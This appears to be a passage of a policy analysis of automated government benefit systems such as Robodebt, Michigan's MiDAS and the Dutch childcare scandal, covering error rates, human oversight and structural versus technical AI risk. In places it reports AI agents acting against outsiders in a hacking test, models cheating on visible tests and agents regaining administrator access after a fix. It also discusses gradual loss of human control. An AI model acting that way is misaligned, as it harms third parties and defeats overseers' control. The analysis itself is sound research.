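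*harm if the model keeps running = 50,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $500,000 a month*

*cost of stopping it = 20,000 × $40 = $800,000 a month*

The agency keeps the model and knowingly makes 6,000 wrong decisions over the six months. Stopping would be cheaper only if the error rate exceeded 3.2%, the rate at which the harm would also reach $800,000 a month.

If a second supplier's model were already cleared and tested, the replacement might take one month instead of six. The agency would then make 1,000 wrong decisions, provided the second model did not share the fault.

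If the agency had instead kept enough trained staff to decide 45,000 claims by hand, it would need temporary workers for only 5,000. Stopping would cost $200,000 a month, so switching the model off at once would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.8%. Keeping trained staff works even if every available model has the same fault. The calculation leaves out the cost of maintaining the staff's skills and the mistakes they would make.

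It also assumes that the agency cares as much about claimants' losses as about its own spending. Households lose the $500,000, while the agency pays to stop using the model. A manager who considers only the agency's budget would keep the faulty model running even when stopping it costs $200,000 a month.

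## What enlarged the harm, and what kept it small

The Pentagon needed seven months to stop using Claude, but in the worst welfare cases the agencies could have stopped the fault much sooner than they did. The table compares the nine cases and adds Amsterdam's abandoned fraud model for contrast. It uses the VA's automated death benefits as the example for benefit offices and the British hacking test as the example for AI agents, because those faults have the clearest figures.

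| Case | System | Origin of the fault | Cases affected | Known error rate | Correction delay | Power over people | Human override | Who found it | Made good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Averaged income | About 433,000 people | Unknown | 52 months | Debts, seized refunds | Very little | Government lawyers, before launch | Refunds and compensation |
| Michigan | Fixed rules | Averaged wages, silence taken as intent | 62,784 findings reviewed | 70% of findings | 22 months | Penalties up to 400%, seized wages | None for automatic findings | Appeal judges | About $21 million refunded, $20 million settlement |
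| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned risk score | Biased selection, harsh recovery rule | 20,022 people selected, 2014–19 | Unknown | 79 months | Stopped payments, large debts | Yes | Deputy ombudsman, later the privacy regulator | €1.7 billion for the whole scandal |
| Aged care | Rules with learned weights | Fast decline missed | Unknown, of about 540,000 | Unknown | 13 months so far | Level of home care | None for ongoing home care | Patients and assessors, then the Ombudsman | 132 decisions changed by June 2026 |
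| VA contracts | Language model | Vague prompt, missing text | Over 2,000 contracts flagged | Unknown | Unknown | Canceled services | Yes | Journalists | Contract values corrected, rest unknown |
| VA death benefits | Fixed rules | Incomplete explanations | About 8,000 grants in a year | 99% flawed, at least 2% wrongly paid | At least 66 months | Monthly payments | None before a grant | VA analyst, before launch | Unknown |
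| Intelligence | Language models | Training that rewards agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Indirect, through policy | Yes | Laboratory researchers | Unknown |
| AI agents | Language models with tools | Pursuit of a test result | 10 of 122 runs | 8% of runs | 3 days | No official power | Testers could stop runs | The institute's security team | Unknown |
| Pentagon | Language model | Contract dispute, no known fault | Unknown | Unknown | 7 months to remove | Indirect, through the military | Unknown | Not applicable | Not applicable |
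| *Amsterdam* | Learned risk score | Biased data, low threshold | Nearly 1,600 applications | Close to caseworkers' | A few months | Investigations | Yes | The city's own tests | Trial ended |

Michigan's 70% is the share of fraud findings that the state reversed, and the 8% for agents is the share of test runs in which an agent acted against outsiders. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary decisions.

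### Why some faults did so much more damage

The VA's death benefits show that a large, long-lasting fault need not be a disaster. At 8,000 flawed grants a year, the VA's system would have made about 44,000 in 66 months, roughly as many as Michigan's 43,928 reversed fraud findings. Both systems repeated their faults for years, and in most of these cases no employee checked the result. Michigan's errors led to bankruptcies, but most of the VA's flawed grants were justified payments sent with a letter that explained the decision badly.

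The systems differed mainly in what happened when they lacked information. The VA's software passed doubtful claims to an employee. In Michigan, MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. When people did not reply, Robodebt averaged their income, and the Dutch office stopped their benefits. The three most harmful systems therefore put the burden of proof on the citizen. The aged care system does this in a milder form, because a person who receives too little help has to ask for a review.

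Automatic enforcement increased the harm in Australia and Michigan, where software seized tax refunds without an official's involvement. But disasters can happen without automatic enforcement. Dutch caseworkers stopped payments by hand, and families still lost a whole year's benefit over a missing signature.

Officials dismissed early warnings in all three of these cases and at the VA, so the problems took longer to correct. The British hacking test is the clearest counterexample, since the institute stopped every run within about an hour of noticing the problem.

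There is much weaker evidence that lost staff skills or difficulty abandoning a system enlarged the harm. Michigan had planned to cut about a third of the agency's staff, but the remaining investigators often repeated the software's errors because they followed the same rules. Robodebt's staff knew how to check a debt but were not allowed to. The governments of Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands could switch off the faulty part of their systems and keep paying benefits. Only the Pentagon clearly struggled to stop using its AI model, and nobody had found a dangerous error in that model.

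Dependence in the strict sense therefore explains little of the harm in the older welfare cases. It may matter more for language models, which agencies can build into many steps of their work at once. Robodebt was a separate scheme that the government could end by announcement, whereas Claude was part of several military systems.

Amsterdam is the closest comparison to the Dutch tax authority, because both used a biased learned risk score. The city ran a small pilot, set its goals in advance and kept its caseworkers. All three limited the damage, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Even without these safeguards, a false flag in Amsterdam would have led to an investigation rather than directly to a debt of thousands of euros.

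### A sample made of failures

Inquiries investigate systems that hurt people, rather than those that deliver benefits on time. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They collected 61 automated systems that governments had paused, canceled or banned, including Robodebt and MiDAS. Their list can't show what share of all systems fail, because it doesn't count the systems that continued.

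The list probably leaves out many failures too. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge. Faults that no journalist, auditor or lawyer noticed would seldom appear on it. Failures of learned models may be especially likely to be missing, since their mistakes differ from person to person and look less like a scandal with one cause.

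Studying mainly systems that failed also makes ignored warnings look more telling than they may be. Suppose 10 of 100 government systems fail badly, and officials had dismissed an early complaint about each of the ten. If they had also dismissed complaints about 80 of the 90 systems that worked, the failure rate among systems with a dismissed complaint would be 11% (10 ÷ 90), compared with 10% overall. Inquiries rarely examine the systems that worked. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the VA and Michigan, because both systems were faulty and the question is why one did more damage.

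Most of the welfare evidence also comes from fixed rules without AI, so it can't show how often a language model would be wrong.

### How often people get it wrong

An automated system can make many mistakes and still be better than what it replaced. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-aid program, state employees decide most cases using ordinary software. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the program's payment error rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, slightly below the previous year's 10.93% (USDA, 2025).

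Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that this rate comes from monthly reviews, in which state auditors reexamine the files of a random sample of households and interview them again. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid, leaving out differences below a threshold, which was $56 in 2024. It does not measure fraud, and it includes errors caused by recipients, such as forgetting to report a new job, as well as those caused by caseworkers.

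The size of an error rate depends on whether it counts people or money. *Certification des comptes du régime général de sécurité sociale et du CPSTI* (2026), by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found a financial error in one in nine new pensions for former employees in 2025. Yet the pension offices' errors came to only 1% of the value of new pensions. Uncorrected errors in French family benefits paid in 2024 came to €6.8 billion, or 8.5% of the total, according to a report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

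People can also repeat one mistake thousands of times across an agency without an algorithm. Nearly 60% of the SNAP money Alaska paid out in fiscal year 2023 was overpaid because the state misapplied a waiver of the usual rules, according to the data dashboard *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*

These figures set a fairly low bar for accuracy, but they don't excuse Michigan. A caseworker who misjudges a SNAP payment usually gives a household somewhat too much or too little, while MiDAS accused people of a crime and multiplied the debt by up to five.

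### Automation that reduced errors or reached more people

France has used employers' wage data in almost the opposite way from Robodebt. Since March 2025, its family benefits offices have used the data to fill in recipients' income declarations for two benefits, one for people with low earnings and one for people with little or no income. Recipients check the amounts, add anything missing and confirm the declaration, or ask for a correction. About 6.4 million people now receive these forms, according to the benefits agency Cnaf's own account, *Solidarité à la source, un an après* (2026).

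In January 2026, recipients confirmed 96% of the forms without changes. This doesn't show that the forms were accurate, since many Robodebt recipients also confirmed a figure that later produced a false debt. Better evidence is that the new system led the Cour des comptes to certify the family benefits accounts for 2025, though with reservations, after it had been unable to certify those for 2024. The Cour also cites the agency's estimate that the system saved €1.1 billion in 2025. However, a report to the Assemblée nationale describes the results of the agency's reforms as still limited and notes that the government had presented this reform as a "miracle cure".

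Unlike Robodebt, the French system collects income figures monthly and shows them to the recipient before calculating the benefit. A warehouse worker who lost his job in June could check that no wages were listed for July, and object if any were.

Data matching can also find people who are missing out on support. The French agency told almost 100,000 recipients of housing aid that they might qualify for the low-earnings benefit, and 10,500 of them now receive it. In two London boroughs, officials matched records for 2,934 customers who had fallen behind on their water bills. Trust for London's *Automating access to water social tariffs* reports that 1,234 of them qualified for a cheaper rate but were not getting it. The pilot enrolled them automatically, which saved each household an average of £316. If a match was wrong, someone got a discount by mistake, which is much easier to put right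 than a false accusation of fraud.

Learned models have helped in harder decisions too. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children reported to a US child protection agency as possible victims of abuse or neglect. For randomly chosen families, social workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal from home, but they were free to ignore it. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families overall.

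A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. The first trial belongs to a research program led by the developer of the tool it tested, but one outcome came from hospital records, which neither she nor the social workers controlled.

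### The case against waiting

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of the research organization Forethought argues that governments can also do harm by adopting AI too slowly. She warns that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than the companies it has to regulate, so it might fail to understand fast-moving dangers or depend on those companies for advice. After a crisis, it might rush to adopt AI with little testing and few experts of its own. Agencies that start earlier can learn on less important tasks and build safeguards as they go.

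The London figures give her argument some support. Before the pilot, 42% of the matched customers in arrears were paying more than they needed to, and no inquiry would have counted them as victims of a failed system. The VA's contract review is also an example of haste, since its tool was written in a day to meet a 30-day deadline. But a presidential order set that deadline, so the case doesn't show that slow adoption causes a later rush.

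Since Vaintrob wrote, federal agencies have reported many more uses of AI, though a longer list doesn't mean they use it well. Her case depends on agencies turning early gains into expertise. If they instead use the gains to cut staff who understand the work, as US benefit agencies may now be doing, early adoption makes a later crisis harder to handle. Vaintrob herself recommends backup systems and qualified staff who can step in when automation fails.

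Safeguards can also cause delay. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) describes a security law that lets software teams choose from about 300 controls. Managers who fear blame routinely make teams implement all of them, which takes time away from testing. She worried that the Biden administration's AI rules would harden in the same way. Some formal public consultations take four years on average, by which time the technology would be obsolete. This is a good reason to prefer a few safeguards that address the causes of harm over a long checklist.

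### Which safeguards address which causes

Piloting a system in stages limits how many people it can harm. Nine of the 61 systems that Redden and colleagues collected ended after a pilot, before full rollout. But a pilot helps only if a bad result can stop the launch. In Robodebt's pilots, about 60% of recipients did not make contact, and the department went ahead anyway. A pilot also needs to test the system that the agency will use. In a small trial in Australia, aged-care assessors could override the algorithm, but the government then removed that power.

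Published error rates make a fault harder to deny. SNAP's rates come from random samples, so they don't depend on victims complaining, and USDA requires any state with a rate of 6% or more to plan how it will correct the causes. Even so, the national rate has barely changed in a year. A 2025 law strengthens the incentive to reduce errors from October 2027, when states at or above 6% must start paying at least 5% of the cost of benefits.

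This pressure could do harm because the payment error rate is based on samples of households that receive benefits, so it misses families the state wrongly turns away. A state could improve its published rate by refusing doubtful applications, and Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program. An agency that publishes an error rate needs to sample refusals as carefully as payments.

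Independent auditors can find a repeated fault that the agency has missed or dismissed. The VA's inspector general did this with the death benefits, though more than five years late. An audit's value depends on access to the original evidence. In Australia, officials misled the investigators in the Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry into Robodebt, and the scheme's defenders could then cite the inquiry's report. Redden and colleagues linked 12 of the canceled systems to a critical government review. Nearly all of those had also attracted critical media coverage, so it is hard to know what the reviews would have achieved alone.

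Suspending automatic collection during an appeal would have spared Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund Michigan seized even though he had appealed on time. But it would have helped only about 7% of the accused. According to the state's figures, claimants had taken 4,955 cases through the appeals process, while 62,784 findings went unchallenged. To protect the rest, the agency would have had to obtain evidence of intent, or at least proof that the person had received the letter, before collecting anything.

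Keeping the capacity to do the work manually makes it easier to notice a fault and stop the system, as it did in Amsterdam. France is losing some of this capacity even as its data improve. On-site checks fell by 46% between 2019 and 2024 and by another 9% in 2025, although the Cour des comptes considers them the most effective kind of check. It blames this fall for a general decline in the detection of overpayments. Better data at the start of a process evidently don't replace people who can investigate what the data leave out.

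### Does a human check help?

Many governments rely on a simpler safeguard, having a person review the algorithm's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make a faulty system look safe and let the agency and its supplier escape responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in advance, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

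Several experiments support his doubts. In one, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Yiling Chen gave people risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The scores did not make people's decisions more accurate, and sometimes widened racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

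The child protection trials show that Green's conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, about five social workers discussed each case, and they had information that the model lacked, such as the details of the latest call. The researchers estimate that the workers probably did better than the model would have done alone. Michigan's investigators had none of these advantages. Human review seems to help when the reviewer has information the model lacks, enough time and the power to disagree. Australia's aged-care assessors have such information but not the power to disagree.

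Software can make the reviewer's job easier. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which a language model compares a SNAP file's documents with the caseworker's entries and flags particular discrepancies before the state pays. He assumed that each flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags are real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those. In an hour they would correct:

*12 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 7.7 errors*

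Without flags, a reviewer would need 10 minutes to search one part of a file, such as earnings, and would have a 50% chance of fixing any errors there. Even if every part contained an error, the reviewer would average only three successful corrections an hour. In the full simulation, review guided only by risk scores cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with flags. This advantage follows largely from the simulation's assumptions, though it held across a wide range of them. Nobody has yet shown that a model can flag errors this well in practice, and the model would also miss wages from a job that appears nowhere in the file.

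Reviewers may also get worse with time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only monitor a system lose the skills they need when it fails. It recommends measuring how well oversight works instead of assuming it works. A benefit agency could add 50 files with deliberate mistakes to its caseworkers' normal workload. If they caught only 20, and caught real mistakes at the same rate, human review would reduce a 2% error rate only to 1.2%.

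## Whether technical and structural risk can be separated

A caseworker who has spent two years approving a model's suggestions may no longer notice when one is wrong. If the model suggests refusing a valid claim and she approves the refusal, the harm has both a technical cause (the model's error) and a structural one (the agency let her skills fade). Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to divide such harm between the two.

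### Where the distinction comes from

In 2019 most analysts sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, taken by a careless engineer or a malicious user. They proposed that analysts also take a structural perspective and study how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the technology in turn.

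"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" distinguishes technical from structural risk by what would have had to change to prevent the harm. If a more careful engineer would have prevented it, it makes sense to look for better engineers. But often another engineer under the same pressure would have done much the same. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

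A technology can cause structural harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. According to one disputed interpretation of the First World War, Europe's railways did this because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war.

### A category or a way of looking?

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that structural risk is primarily a perspective on risk, in response to writers who had treated it as a third category beside accidents and misuse. A company that skips safety tests to beat a rival creates a risk of accidents with a structural cause, so that risk would belong in both the accident and structural categories. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can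 still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Clarke later became more doubtful, writing in a comment that harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that it is unclear what "mostly" incentives would mean.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wants people to stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse. He is mainly concerned with the risk that AI wipes out humanity, which he considers largely structural, like climate change. He thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for this because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He also rejects "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, when in his view many people would knowingly accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

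Several replies to Krueger's post discussed what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with obvious dangers that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded this was a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to expect more careful developers to solve the problem, when the incentives push developers to be less careful.

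Robodebt partly supports both of them. The savings forecast put pressure on everyone involved, yet the Royal Commission could still name people who had failed to ask obvious questions. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes what officials did when they kept a scheme running after lawyers had warned them. The law makes finer distinctions, and a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists several, including recklessness and negligence. The later misfeasance claim over Robodebt depended on such distinctions.

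### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers debated a similar question long before modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one step leads to the next with little chance to intervene. Robodebt's collection process was tightly coupled, since an unanswered letter could lead to a debt and then to a seized tax refund without an official looking at the case.

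Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that a good explanation of an accident must go beyond blame and include the organization around the machine. The industry magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem is in the design and in how the parts interact. In a passage reproduced in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), she attributes accidents to "inadequate control" at each level of a system, from its development to its daily operation.

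On this view, Robodebt's software and its managers were parts of one system, which produced an unlawful result even though each part did its job. Apart from ordinary bugs, the software divided the wages correctly, the letters went out, and the tax office handed over refunds as ordered.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this research to AI, distinguishes a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from the harm itself. The best protection is to design the system without the hazard. Michigan's rule that silence proved intent was a hazard even before MiDAS accused anyone. The Dutch benefits office could have removed a hazard by reclaiming only the money a family was not entitled to. Small mistakes then could not have become large debts, even if the model or the caseworkers chose badly whom to check.

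*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three past technological disasters that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. This account fits Robodebt, which the department launched despite alarming pilot results, but not Amsterdam, where the pilot led the city to end the project.

### Repairing one side at a time

One way to test the distinction is to repair only one side and see how much harm remains. In an invented example, a benefit agency has a faulty model, and the institution around it is weak because managers ignore complaints and collect debts before appeals are over. The table gives the yearly harm in millions of dollars.

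| | Weak institution | Repaired institution |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | 100 | 5 |
| Repaired model | 10 | 0.5 |

If the agency repairs the model first, it removes $90 million of harm. If it repairs the institution first, only $5 million is left, and repairing the model then removes $4.5 million. The institution's repair likewise removes $95 million or $9.5 million, depending on when it comes:

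*model first: 90 + 9.5 = 99.5*

*institution first: 95 + 4.5 = 99.5*

Measured separately against the original situation, the repairs appear to prevent $185 million of harm in total, almost twice the harm that existed. The harm therefore has no unique division between technical and structural risk.

This happens because the two causes multiply, just as the error rate and the correction delay do in the formula for wrong decisions. Repairing the model cuts the harm to a tenth, and repairing the institution cuts it to a twentieth:

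*100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5*

Game theorists can still divide the harm into shares using the Shapley value, which averages each repair's effect over both orders. The model's share is $47.25 million and the institution's is $52.25 million. These shares don't predict what either repair would achieve, because neither repair removes its assigned amount in either order, though they may be a fair way to split a bill.

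Some harms can be divided clearly between technical and structural causes. If a model wrongly refuses 60 people and a broken telephone line keeps 40 others from applying, fixing the model helps 60 people and fixing the line helps 40, whichever is done first. Whether the two kinds of risk can be separated therefore depends on the case.

### What the test finds in three cases

For Robodebt, either the technical or the structural repair would have been nearly enough on its own. If the software had used people's actual fortnightly income, the warehouse worker would have owed nothing. If officials had acted on the legal advice of 2014, the scheme would not have started in that form. Even if they had waited until late January 2017 to act, about 99,400 people would have received averaged debts instead of 433,000, a reduction of 77%.

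But separating the two risks first requires deciding whether the averaging rule was a technical or a structural fault. It was part of the software, which makes it technical. Yet the department used it because collecting fortnightly figures from employers would have taken up the staff time that the scheme was meant to save. Fixing the rule would have meant giving up much of the forecast savings, and no programmer could have made that decision.

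Technical and structural risk are easier to separate in the Dutch case, because fixing each would have addressed a different harm. An unbiased model would have reduced the discrimination, and a fairer recovery rule would have prevented most of the large debts.

For AI agents, the British hacking test comes close to an experiment. Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while the other six models did so in one of their 79 runs (1.3%). Changing the model in much the same setup therefore made a large difference, although some of the other models may have lacked the skill. Vaid's experiments kept the model and changed the setup. Telling the model, in one sentence of its instructions, that work passing the visible tests was accepted made cheating far more common.

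A repair can also leave the cause in place. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fixed the weakness its agents had used but left them with the same reason to look for another, and the agents soon regained administrator access.

### Causes that run in both directions

The repair test assumes that changing the model leaves the institution as it was. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024, last revised May 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It sorts structural risks by what came first. Sometimes an existing structure leads to a dangerous use of AI, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested model. Sometimes AI changes the structure, as recommendation algorithms may have done by making politics more polarized. In a feedback loop, each makes the other worse. Kilian admits that this classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because every interaction sets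 off others.

A government's dependence on AI can grow through such a loop. Robodebt's forecast savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, so the savings target shaped the system's design. A system can also affect an agency's staffing. An agency that expects a model to take over medical assessments has little reason to train new assessors, and young employees have little reason to learn the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before the model works. Once few assessors are left, the agency needs the model even if it turns out worse than promised.

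Kilian describes a similar loop among suppliers. A government that hurries to keep up with its rivals has to choose among the leading products, which makes it more dependent on a few companies and increases their power.

In the invented example, a loop would change the figures in the table. Suppose the agency repairs the model and the harm falls from $100 million to $10 million a year. Complaints become rare, so the agency dismisses most of its reviewers. Each remaining mistake then lasts three times as long, and the harm rises to $30 million. The repair was still worth making, but if a later update brings back the old fault, the harm will be $300 million a year instead of $100 million.

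Nobody has measured how strong such loops are in government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that they can become irreversible, because delegation weakens human abilities until people can no longer contest the decisions. Each of these steps could be weaker than the argument requires. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills can fade within months, but Michigan and the Netherlands were still able to switch off the faulty parts of their systems after years of use.

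### Why the distinction is still useful

The people who can repair a model usually can't repair the institution around it. An engineer can retrain a model that misreads hospital letters, but it takes legislators to reduce a 400% penalty, as Michigan's eventually did. A reply to Krueger makes the same point about guns, arguing that safety protocols can prevent accidental shootings on film sets, while school shootings call for better laws and security.

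Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks, groups risks by their remedies instead of by the harm they cause. It covers technical measures against misuse and misalignment but leaves out the gradual loss of human control, a structural risk that the company expects to need "a bespoke approach". This division of labor is reasonable for an AI company, provided that somebody else addresses the structural risks.

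Some harm also occurs when a system does exactly what it is told. An obedient AI agent, told to average wages, would have sent Robodebt's demands just as the old software did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly increase the risk that people will use it to cause a catastrophe. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but that good governance would still be essential.

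A sound model can also fail to help because of the institution that uses it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a model that correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up, a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved.

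### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues extend the structural argument to whole societies. They think states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to voters, even if elections continued.

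The same thing could happen in the economy and in culture, and each change would make the others harder to resist. For instance, a state might tax AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. All this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions correctly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could permanently lose its influence and possibly die out.

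The part of their argument closest to the welfare cases is that officials can question or refuse an order. A Centrelink employee, for example, told a journalist about Robodebt's missing checks. An agency run by obedient AI agents would have had no such employee. But human objections achieved little at the time, and Robodebt continued for almost three more years.

The change might not look like replacement at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A caseworker who approves a model's drafts without reading them can close more files than a colleague who reads them, and a manager who compares only the number of files closed will promote the faster caseworker.

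Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. If AI reliably served the heads of governments and companies, it would warn them before they lost control, and they would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports part of this view, arguing that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

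Davidson's objection makes the extinction scenario less convincing, but it does little to reassure people who live on benefits, because they can lose their power even if ministers keep all of theirs. It also matters whom a government's AI serves, since a model aligned with the department's savings target could have run Robodebt very efficiently.

Davidson also expects society to deal with the problems as they emerge, because a gradual change leaves time to understand it. The welfare cases suggest that dealing with a problem can take years, even when the fault is simple and the victims complain. But those victims were mostly poor, and governments might react faster to a loss that affected everybody.

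Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, developments reinforce the danger and nothing counters them strongly enough to change the outcome. Jedlička thinks this ignores how people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight, so that a trend can stall or reverse. The welfare cases provide some evidence for this view. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal, and Australian claimants won two settlements. However, both came after years of harm, and people could sue because independent courts still existed and the responsible officials were human.

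### Too much state or too little

Bullock and colleagues build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state and the rest of society keep each other in check. They worry that AI that performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks could upset this balance in either direction. It could help a state watch and control everyone, or make private groups so capable that the state loses its authority.

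This account gives equal weight to a state that becomes too weak and one that no longer needs its citizens, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* does not. It is therefore compatible with Vaintrob's concern that governments may adopt AI too slowly to keep up with the companies they regulate. Bullock and colleagues recommend both technical safeguards and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI. The second recommendation is hard to carry out, as Green's review of human oversight policies found.

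A state can be too strong and too weak at the same time, which the image of a corridor also fails to capture. Robodebt made the department both. The department now sent as many notices in a week as it used to review files in a year, so its power to make demands grew about fiftyfold. But its staff no longer asked employers for pay records, so it was less able to tell whether people owed the money.
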